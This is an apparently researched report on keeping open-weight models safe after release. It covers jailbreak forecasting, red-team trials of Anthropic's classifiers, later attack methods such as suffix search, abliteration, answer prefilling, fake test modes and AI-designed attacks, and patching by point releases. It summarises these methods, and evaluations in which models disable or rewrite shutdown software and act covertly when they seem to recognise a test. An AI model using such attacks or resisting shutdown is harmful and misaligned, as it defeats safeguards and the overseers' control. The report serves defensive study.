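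Most of the misuse forecasts estimated the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by only 0.17 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

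Open-weight developers could use this method before release, since they can read the probabilities from their own models. But they would have to guess how many prompts people will send, because nobody counts the prompts sent to downloaded copies. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests behind them, and a popular model could easily receive far more. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model or people who use it in new ways. They suggest updating the forecasts as people use the model, which is possible only for a hosted model.

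### When an attacker keeps trying

An attacker can also try many versions of a single harmful request until one succeeds, which researchers call a best-of-N attack. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of 1,000 attempts per request from 100.

The obvious method is to take each request's success rate in the first 100 attempts and assume it will stay the same. This goes wrong for requests that never succeeded. The method gives them a rate of zero and predicts that they will fail forever, although by the rule of three their true rate could be as high as 3%. Feng and colleagues instead estimate how the success rates are spread across all the requests, including the very low ones. This leads to a simple formula:

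*share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^b*

The exponent *b* is smaller when many requests have only a tiny chance of success. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and *b* is 0.3, about 10% will remain unbroken after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two target models and two automated judges. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, though usually by only a point or two. The ranking of the attacks could also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a developer that allowed only one attempt per request would have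 misjudged which attack was the greater threat over many attempts.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the formula. In experiments on five small open-weight models, the exponent drifted as the number of attempts grew. Biroli's alternative formula uses five numbers for each model and predicted the results of up to 10,000 attempts from data on at most 100. Under this formula, the exponent eventually rises, so a fixed exponent fitted to a short test would make the target look safer than it is. Both formulas fit the available data fairly well, but their predictions differ at the large numbers of attempts that matter most after an open release. Neither covers attackers who use each failure to improve the next attempt.

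One success in 1,000 attempts is more useful to some attackers than to others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if it works every time. An attack with a 50% chance per attempt will almost certainly work at least once in ten attempts, but has only a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. Someone trying to steal a company's passwords through its agent needs just one success, but reliability matters much more to a novice who wants help with a weapon, because they need many correct answers and can't tell which ones are wrong. Test reports should give both the chance that an attack works at least once and the chance that it works every time.

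### One system, two trials

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' messages to a model and the model's replies, went through two large trials with different results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty on an early version guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's post of the same name (2025) reports on a later public trial. In both, participants' main goal was to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to every forbidden question.

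| | Private bounty | Public trial |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week, February 3–10, 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automated grader |
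| Answered every question | None of 113 reports | Four participants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The private trial produced no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate is then 0.00064 per hour, or 2.4 jailbreaks over the public trial's 3,700 hours. The one jailbreak in the public trial is therefore well within the range consistent with the private result. If the true rate was the same in both trials and they produced one jailbreak in total, the chance of it falling in the public trial was 44%.

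Luck is a less likely explanation for the four participants who passed every level. If the success rate had been the same in the bounty and the public trial, the chance of all four being in the public trial would be about 4%, so that trial was probably easier. It had fewer questions, and its grader gave much quicker feedback than a real criminal would get. The defences may also have differed. The version used in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for normal use, and Anthropic had since built one that refused much less.

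The timing also shows why a constant rate per hour is a poor assumption. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If the trial had lasted five days, Anthropic would have reported a clean result. Participants needed time to work through the levels and learn how the system behaved, and the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may have encouraged more effort.

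The private bounty's result of zero depends on what counts as a failure. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a mistake in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the classifier had worked correctly. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but the answers would have been just as useful to an attacker. Counting this report as a success would raise the upper bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n.

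Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the public trial, so participants faced fixed defences, as attackers do after an open release. The trial was still a milder test than an open release, because participants could not see the weights or switch the classifiers off.

### What would make the estimates more credible?

Developers should report how much effort went into an attack, since "no serious flaws found" could follow an afternoon of testing or a year of it. Sharma and colleagues set a good example by estimating hours from usage logs, checking the estimates against participants' reports, and publishing a range. They also reported the prizes, the number of active testers and the rules for retries. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the clean result look stronger than it was.

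It also helps to hold some attackers back until the end, so that nobody has trained the model on their methods. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. An improved version of the classifiers, built to block questions about chemical weapons, stopped over 95% of them. Human attackers nevertheless found a universal jailbreak on the same subject within a week, so testing with held-out prompts cannot replace testing by people whose methods were not used in training. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the successor system, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions, along with red-teamers recruited through the bug-bounty company HackerOne.

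Two teams that work separately can also provide a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. If one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. Together they have found 58, which leaves about 42. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws. *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes a related method in which developers plant errors on purpose. If testers find 70 of 100 planted errors and 70 unplanted ones, about 30 unplanted errors probably remain. An AI developer could try this by training a few hidden triggers into a test copy, although natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Both methods need countable flaws, so the problem with *N* applies to them too.

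Finally, developers could publish a discovery curve, which shows how many flaws testers had found after each hour of work. Finding 50 flaws is more reassuring if 45 turned up in the first tenth of the testing than if new ones were still turning up steadily at the end. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson reports that in large programs the chance of a failure after *t* hours of testing and repair tends to fall as k/t, where *k* is a constant. This is much slower than most people would hope. At that rate, testers would find about the same number of new flaws each time the total hours doubled. If they were still finding one new flaw every 100 hours after 4,000 hours, *k* would be 40, and attackers could expect to find about 220 more by the millionth hour.

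## What happens when an attack is invented after the weights are out?

Attackers gain new methods after a model is released, but estimates based on past testing assume they will keep using much the same ones for longer. A developer can test only with the attacks known at the time, while the published weights stay fixed and are exposed to any attack invented later. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) lists 32 representative jailbreak methods from November 2022 to November 2024, 30 of which appeared after Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023.

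One such attack appeared within two weeks of a model's release. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced an automated search for suffixes, strings of characters that make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The search uses the model's gradients, which anyone can calculate for an open-weight model. In a later test in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), 74% of prompts with such suffixes drew harmful answers from another open model, Mistral 7B.

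Llama 3 came out on April 18, 2024. Two months later, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported the finding behind abliteration, that refusals depend largely on a single pattern in a model's activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since found that different kinds of refusal have different patterns, but the simpler account was accurate enough for making abliterated models.

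Attackers also see the defence before they decide how hard to try. *A Few Steps Further* says that the training budget for a fine-tuning attack, "unlike the defense, is chosen after release".

### Newer attacks on unchanged models

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models against 30 attacks first published between October 2023 and December 2025, using the same harmful requests and automated judge throughout. The most resistant model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The attacks succeeded against it only 9% of the time on average, and half of them never worked on it.

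The newer attacks varied widely in how often they worked against gpt-oss-120b. One from October 2025, which presents the request as work on a crime report, succeeded 51% of the time. Another from the same month never succeeded, although it worked 94% of the time against OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.1. One from December succeeded 2% of the time. A frozen model may therefore resist most new attacks and still be very weak against one.

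The most successful attack on gpt-oss-120b, with a success rate of 82%, had been described in February 2025, six months before the model's release. Some failures discovered after a release therefore come from old attacks that the developer missed or did not protect against.

Attackers can also break a new defence by adapting old ideas. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes tests of 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks usually succeeded more than 90% of the time. One of the 12 was Meta-SecAlign, an open-weight model trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. About three months after the model's release, a search that kept adjusting its attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

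Newer models also make better attackers. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine target models in ten-turn conversations. Llama 3.1 70B, by then about a year old, gave fully detailed harmful answers to 33% of 70 requests, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 90%. When the researchers sent the same requests directly, no target did so for more than about 4%. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best attackers, is also an open-weight model.

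Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this effect with more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They removed the refusals of 22 open models so that these would agree to attack, and gave them up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They then compared the results with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For a given target, the success rate *s* followed an S-shaped curve, which can be written roughly like this:

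*ln(s / (1 − s)) = c + k × (attacker's ability − target's ability)*

Here *c* and *k* are constants fitted to each target. A released model's ability stays the same, but attackers can keep switching to better models. In an invented example, an attacker succeeds 10% of the time, so the left side is about −2.2. A newer attacker that adds 2.2 to it would succeed 50% of the time, and adding another 2.2 would raise that to 90%. A model can therefore look safe for a long time and then become vulnerable within one or two generations of attackers.

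Four early Llama models, including three sizes of Llama 2, were much harder to break than the curve predicts. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that heavy safety tuning can keep a model resistant to stronger attackers for longer. This is good news for developers who test and retrain before release, but the study tested only attacks made through ordinary text, not those that use the weights.

### AI systems that design attacks

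By 2026, AI agents were also inventing new attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 published methods for finding attack suffixes, a program for scoring them and a fixed computing budget. The agent then proposed, built and tested its own methods. The first target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one of the filter models OpenAI released in October 2025.

The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The best published method got the filter to pass 48% of them as safe. The best methods from the agent's two runs reached 75% and 80%. Agents also developed methods on small, unrelated models, using random text as the goal. When the researchers applied these methods to Meta-SecAlign-70B, the best ones made it follow a planted instruction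 in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%.

The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of published attacks. This is only mildly reassuring, since that library keeps growing. *Claudini* describes the potential for serious misuse as limited, partly because the methods require access to the target's weights. That requirement is an obstacle to attacking hosted models but not open ones. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude at designing attacks, so attackers have a capable assistant that nobody can withdraw.

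*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 47 known attacks and had an agent running on Kimi K3 rewrite them, combine them and devise new ones. Rewriting improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 19% to 47%. An attack that replaces words with emoji went from 0.5% to 60.5%. A developer who sees an old attack fail shouldn't assume that a rewritten version would fail too.

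Ma and colleagues then stopped changing the attacks and tried a selection of the best on 50 new requests. On gpt-oss-120b, the original attacks succeeded 10% to 44% of the time and the evolved ones 74% to 100%. The agent had refined the attacks on this model, as anyone with a downloaded copy could. The evolved attacks also worked better than the originals on GLM-5.3-Flash, a much newer open-weight model that the agent had not used to refine them, succeeding 30% to 92% of the time compared with 4% to 68%.

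*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in gpt-oss-120b. It describes AI attackers trained on eight harmful tasks and tested on 39 others. Their average success rate on the first attempt ranged from 54% to 63% across three training methods.

AI also shortens the time between an attack's publication and its use. Fang and colleagues' system took an average of 28 minutes to turn a research paper into a working attack, and for eight of the 30 attacks it had no code from the inventors. Developers can use the same tools before release, but only with the papers and agents available then.

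| Model and release | Later method | Gap | What the method changes | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Automated suffixes, July 2023 | Under two weeks | The prompt | 74% in a later test on Mistral 7B |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Removing the "refusal direction", June 2024 | Two months | The activations | Refusals largely disabled |
| Llama 3.1 70B, July 2024 | Reasoning models as attackers, August 2025 | About a year | The conversation | 33%, against at most 4% for direct requests |
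| Meta-SecAlign, July 2025 | Search adapted to the defence, October 2025 | Three months | Text that an agent reads | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Crime-report framing, October 2025 | Two months | The prompt | 51% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, October 2025 | AI-designed suffix search, March 2026 | Five months | The text the filter checks | 80%, against 48% for the best earlier method |
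| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | AI-evolved attacks, October 2026 | 14 months | The prompt or conversation | 74–100%, against 10–44% for original attacks |

The gaps don't show how long a model stays safe, because researchers choose which models to attack and a criminal may use a method long before anyone publishes it. The success rates are not comparable between rows, and some published rates are too high. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated 11 attacks on 12 models and counted only complete answers to the original harmful question. Some attacks succeeded much less often than their inventors had reported, because rewording the request had changed what it asked for.

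### Filters that nobody retrains

The operator of a frozen model can put a filter in front of it, but the filter goes out of date too. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month and left it unchanged for the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the filter every week, using its own classifications as labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging one harmless request in 1,000. At the same false-alarm rate, the unchanged filter caught 95.8%. Human labels brought no further improvement.

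Filters may well decay faster in practice. Piet and colleagues had to simulate much of the attack traffic, using votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks. They also covered only human-written jailbreaks that fit in one message and work for many requests, and they assumed attackers knew nothing about the filter.

Even weekly retraining did little against an unfamiliar kind of attack. Among prompts that drew harmful answers, the retrained filter caught only 14% of those with automatically generated suffixes and 10% of those from another automated method. A separate monitor caught 79% and 51%, respectively. It extracts a suspected jailbreak from a prompt and tries it with other harmful requests, so it doesn't need earlier examples of the same technique. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a similar weakness in LlamaGuard-8B, from the family of filters that Thinking Machines recommends to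 Inkling's users. LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of plain unsafe prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% when researchers disguised them in three ways it hadn't been trained on.

The provider of a hosted model can retrain its filter on traffic from all its customers, but a business that runs its own copy has only its own traffic to train on, which may be too little. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained filter caught 97.3% of jailbreaks instead of 99.8%, with three false alarms per 1,000 harmless requests. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that goes off when incoming attacks no longer resemble the known ones. A business could use it to learn when its filter is out of date, though someone would still have to update the filter.

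### If fine-tuning removes refusals, do new jailbreaks matter?

A new jailbreak adds little for a criminal who runs a private copy of the model, because they could already remove its safeguards through fine-tuning or abliteration. But an outsider attacking an honest business can only send messages to its copy of the model or plant text for it to read, so a new jailbreak may be what they need.

The open release also helps attackers prepare. They can download the same weights, practise in private for as long as they like and send the company only the finished attack. The failed attempts would not appear in the company's logs. Practice can also take little computing power. *Claudini* limited each attack on the filter to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which one Nvidia H100 chip could probably perform in less than an hour.

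A business can make this practice less useful by fine-tuning its copy or adding instructions outsiders can't see. But these changes aren't reliable protection, because attacks often work on models other than the ones their designers practised on. The evolved attacks that Ma and colleagues selected succeeded an average of 65% of the time on three models the agent had never practised on.

### How testers can prepare

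Testers can't try an attack that doesn't exist yet, but they can simulate the problem by keeping whole families of attack out of the training data, not just individual prompts. If the model trains on 900 role-play prompts and is tested on 100 more, a good score shows only that it has learned to resist role-play attacks. Testers could also divide the attacks by date, so that the model trains on those published up to a year before release and is tested on later ones.

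Testers should still try the attacks that already exist. Kuo and colleagues used simple attacks on defences against fine-tuning, including abliteration and prefilling, which supplies the opening words of a model's answer. Both were well known, but earlier researchers had not tried them on those defences.

How much a test can show about future attacks is limited by the number of attack families it covers. If attacks from 30 independent families all fail, the rule of three puts the share of future families that could succeed at up to 10%, with 95% confidence, even if the testers tried thousands of prompts from each family. Five of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues ran on gpt-oss-120b succeeded at least 20% of the time. If new attacks came from the same mix, the chance that the next ten would all have success rates below 20% is (25/30)¹⁰, or about 16%.

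Some defences work well against types of attack they weren't trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that adjusts parts of a model's internal processing. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96% of attacks on average, about the same as a version also trained on human-written jailbreaks and automatically generated suffixes. On a separate test, both versions refused needlessly about 10% of the time.

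A good score of this kind still doesn't measure how well a defence withstands attackers who study it. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends telling human testers how the defences work and letting them look for ways round them. In a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest collectively succeeded in every case.

Testers can also look for weaknesses that many attacks exploit. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, compare requests that mean the same thing but take different forms, such as a single message and a series of messages, or an original and its translation. If a model refuses one form and answers another, the developer has found a general weakness without guessing the next jailbreak. Broomfield and colleagues propose a filter that rewrites each request into a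 form that is easier to judge.

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI system propose and test explanations for why attacks on coding agents succeed. Attacks based on these explanations worked 47.0% of the time on new cases, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. Some weaknesses recurred across different agents, and these are the most worth repairing before release. Others appeared only in particular settings, so a developer who repairs the common weaknesses will still miss some.

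Finally, developers and operators can plan for the refusals to fail. Developers can test the model without its safeguards as well as with them, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* recommends. Operators can assume that an attacker already controls their copy and check what the model could do. If an agent that summarises web pages has no access to passwords, a new jailbreak cannot make it reveal them.

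## Can a new version serve as the patch?

When someone finds a flaw in a released open-weight model, the developer can train against it and publish new weights. Developers now often publish such small revisions, called point releases. DeepSeek names them by date, so V4 Pro 0813 is the version from August 13, 2026. A point release protects only the people who replace their old weights with the new ones.

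For this to work as a patch, the developer has to learn of the flaw and fix it in the new weights, and people running the old version have to switch. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version has to rebuild that copy from the new one. To reduce deliberate misuse, the old version would also have to lose its appeal to attackers. For honest users, the result is roughly:

*share of copies protected = r × f × m*

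Here *r* is the chance that the developer learns of the flaw, *f* is the chance that the new weights fix it, and *m* is the share of copies whose operators switch. The provider of a hosted model switches everyone at once, so *m* is 1. If *r* is 90% and *f* is 70%, the hosted fix protects 63% of users on average. For an open model, suppose that 40% of copies are fine-tuned, and that operators replace 60% of the ordinary copies but only 20% of the fine-tuned ones. Then *m* is 44%, and the new version protects about 28% of copies on average. These numbers are invented, but they show how several moderate losses can combine into a large one.

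### An old jailbreak that still worked

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 as a successor to V3.2. The following month, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of whether the model would refuse harmful requests. It refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. FAR.AI then tried three attacks that need little skill.

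| What the attack does | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates a developer's test mode | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Claims special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system message |
| Forges the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both messages and the start of the answer |

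No attack succeeded less than 98% of the time in any subject. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were detailed. (The post doesn't state the number of requests. One failure in 250 would give 99.6%.)

Someone had already written the test-mode attack for V3.2 and shared it on social media, and it worked on V4 Pro without changes. DeepSeek could have found it without waiting for a private report. We can't tell whether the company missed it, ignored it or trained against it without success, and DeepSeek does not appear to have answered FAR.AI publicly. V4 Pro did well on the known jailbreaks in StrongREJECT, so a good score on an established set is weak evidence that a model will resist the jailbreaks currently in circulation.

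Struppek and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company could have blocked a fixed piece of text for every customer. The new version didn't contain the fix, so the flaw would have remained even if everyone had installed it. Software engineers use regression tests to check each new release for old failures. A developer could likewise test a new model against every public jailbreak for the previous one, which would have taken a quarter of an hour for this jailbreak.

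### Point releases that were safer

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that safety "improved substantially" between the April version and DeepSeek's next revision, in August. For example, the August version was much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, and its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the study: 16 of what the model can do, 13 of how it tends to behave and 7 of how well it resists attack.

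DeepSeek paid for the assessment but agreed not to review or change it, and fixed the fee in advance. Concordia AI's summary gives no figure for the overall improvement, but it reports that jailbreaks adapted to the model lowered the August version's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The revision therefore seems to have improved the model's ordinary behaviour, but it is less clear that it made the model much harder to attack. Repeating FAR.AI's three attacks on the August weights would be a simple way to check, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

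A second group found similar progress in a smaller model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 without funding from the company. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several evaluations, including scenarios involving blackmail or access to dangerous tools. Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to normal use.

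These assessments also came late for anyone deciding whether to switch. Concordia AI published its findings 15 weeks after the August version came out. Until then, a business that wanted to upgrade for safety had little independent evidence that the new version was safer.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tried to fix a different kind of problem by reducing the ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This goes further than training a model to refuse, and it was a sensible precaution because the refusals turned out to be weak. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer. Six months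 earlier, FAR.AI had reported that a similar attack worked on DeepSeek's model.

### Who switches?

Customers of a hosted model may switch to a new version without knowing it. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports that on September 19, 2026, DeepSeek began sending requests from researchers using its hosted V4 Flash to a newer model without notice. The researchers, who were running an experiment, discovered the change from the model name in the replies and had to discard a set of results. Earlier that month, an instruction that used to shorten the model's reasoning had begun to lengthen it.

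Such surprises are a good reason for a business to run its own copy, which changes only when the business chooses, but they are also a reason to put off installing a safer version. The business has to check that its instructions still work, that the new model does its particular tasks at least as well, and that its other software can handle the new output. The largest models are also a burden to download. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the August weights as 893 GB. The April weights were still on Hugging Face when the August version appeared, so nobody had to switch.

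People will switch quickly if the new model is good and somebody else installs it. Fangcun AI reported that in the week after its release, V4.1 Flash-1017 processed about 33.6 trillion tokens and was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models. But OpenRouter's figures leave out the copies that businesses run on their own machines, and Hugging Face's download counts don't show when somebody stops using a model. So we have no good measure of how long old versions stay in service.

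Users also tend to upgrade for ability, which may not bring better security. F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* ranks GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 models on capability but 24th on its security index. (F5 sells security products.)

Fine-tuned copies are harder to replace. A hospital that has trained a model on its own paperwork can repeat the training on the new version if it kept the data and has the budget. A company that downloaded someone else's fine-tuned model usually has neither the data nor the training procedure. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face labelled as derived from just four open-weight models, all released in 2024 or 2025. If the developer of one of those four published a safer version, the models derived from the old one would stay as they are until their makers rebuilt them, and many makers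 will have moved on to other projects.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0

Stable Diffusion is an earlier and clearer case of users rejecting a safer version. In October 2022, Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model that makes pictures from written descriptions. A month later, Stability AI, which had provided computing power for the project, released version 2.0. Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data much more strictly, so the new model was far worse at producing them.

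Stability AI had also replaced the part of the model that interprets descriptions. Requests for a picture in a named artist's style often stopped working, and add-ons that people had trained for 1.5 did not work with 2.0. Users complained, and Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1 two weeks later, but many people stayed with 1.5 and kept building tools and fine-tuned models around it for years.

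Some of these users wanted sexual images, but others found that 2.0 was worse for their everyday work or broke their tools. A developer that wants people to adopt a safety fix would do better to release it separately from other large changes and keep existing add-ons working where it can.

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset behind Stable Diffusion contained links to images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards. Runway deleted its copy of 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. This broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's page, but other people posted copies on the same website, and users could switch to those by changing the address in their software. The removal may have put off a few newcomers, but it did not affect the copies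 people already had or the many models derived from them.

### Why attackers keep the old version

Honest users at least have a reason to want a safer version. Attackers want the version that helps them most, and can choose among all the versions they can find:

*harm available = max(H(old), H(new))*

*H* is how much harmful help an attacker can get from a version after removing its safeguards. Releasing a new version can't lower the highest *H* among the released versions, because an attacker will keep using the old one if the new one is less dangerous. An attacker may well switch if the new version is more dangerous, but then the release has made things worse.

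Moonshot published the weights of the earlier Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and announced the version with less hacking ability on October 24. Anyone who wanted to use the model for cyberattacks had about three months to download the more capable version, and could still use a saved copy afterwards. Reducing the ability before the July release would have worked much better, because there would have been no earlier weights to go back to.

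Replacing a flawed version could still reduce misuse in a few cases. A careless scammer may use whatever version a popular program installs by default, so changing the default could make that person's work harder. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits private misuse to well-resourced groups. The August weights of V4 Pro would fill at least twelve graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. Someone without such equipment has to rent access from a company that hosts the model, and that company can retire the old version or screen requests to it. Persuading the main hosts to drop a flawed version could therefore reduce misuse more than deleting the original files would, though it won't work for a model that runs on a laptop.

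### Repairs outside the weights

An operator who can't switch may still be able to repair the old copy without changing the weights. The easiest repairs change the text the model reads. Most open-weight models come with a chat template, a small file that formats the conversation for the model. A developer can publish a corrected template, and an operator can add standing instructions. In Fangcun AI's tests, V4.1 Flash-1017 disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of cases after a warning that shutdown was near. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. An operator could include that instruction in every conversation with very little effort, although the model might be less obedient in a long task than in a test.

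Operators can also restrict what outsiders may write. Two of FAR.AI's attacks on V4 Pro required control of the system message or the start of the answer. A business whose website accepts only ordinary user messages blocks both attacks in the form FAR.AI used. This restriction would not stop the old test-mode jailbreak, which needs only the user's message. A criminal with a private copy controls every part of the conversation, so none of these restrictions apply.

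Companion filters give broader protection. Concordia AI tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails, and found that the guardrails improved its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about the shutdown results because the model often seemed to recognise the test. The difference still matters because a business that moves from DeepSeek's hosted service to its own copy could lose the protection without noticing. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) also reports Concordia AI's warning that skilled attackers can get around the safeguards.

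Small add-on weights are the closest thing to a software patch. Han and Takahashi built a set for fine-tuned models that have lost some of their safety training. They compared the model's internal activity on different kinds of request, found a pattern associated with safe behaviour in the original chat model, and made a small file that strengthens it. An operator can load the same file into any model fine-tuned from that original, without further training or knowledge of how the model was fine-tuned, and can remove it if it causes trouble.

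The patch was tested on descendants of two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, using 15 public benchmarks. The Llama descendants had lost an average of 4.9 points on safety, and the patch raised their scores by about 8.5, making them slightly safer than the original model. It restored little of the general ability they had lost. Across safety, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability combined, the patch recovered about 55% of the loss for Llama and 36% for Qwen. In Qwen, gains in safety came with a larger increase in needless refusals or a larger drop in general ability than in Llama.

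The average loss for Llama depends heavily on one of the eight models, the raw version from before chat training, which never had the safety training. Without that model, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1 on safety and from 4.8 to 0.6 on cyber misuse. Some fine-tuned models became safer than the original. An operator should therefore test a copy before patching it, since it may not need repair.

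Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch withstands attackers who adapt to it or have access to the weights. They also warn that publishing such files is risky, because most earlier research on these internal patterns was about weakening refusals. The patch is useful to a company that has inherited a fine-tuned model and wants it to behave better.

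## How have makers of unpatchable chips coped with flaws?

When an open-weight developer publishes a repaired version, honest users can at least install it. Chip makers sometimes can't offer even an installable fix, because they build a small amount of code permanently into the silicon. Phones and games consoles have contained such code for many years, so there is a good record of what happens when it turns out to be flawed.

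### Why the first code is permanent

The boot ROM is the first program a processor runs when a device turns on. Its main job is to load the next program from ordinary storage and check that it came from the manufacturer. The manufacturer digitally signs every program it publishes with a secret key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without that key, but the boot ROM can check one with a matching public key. If the signature is valid, the processor runs that program, which checks the next one in the same way, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call this a chain of trust.

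Nothing checks the boot ROM. Manufacturers make it unchangeable so that attackers can't swap in a version that accepts any program, but this also makes the manufacturers' mistakes permanent. If a flaw lets an attacker run code before the first check, the attacker can load an altered second program that skips the remaining checks. Software updates don't remove the flaw because they replace only the later programs.

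Manufacturers have more options when boot code is in rewritable memory. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models from Google and Anthropic independently found a critical flaw in UEFI, the updatable code that starts most PCs. Attackers could use it to bypass Secure Boot, the PC's version of these signature checks. Although the flaw was 18 years old, manufacturers could still fix it in machines already in use, and updates were rolling out in December.

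### checkm8 and the iPhone

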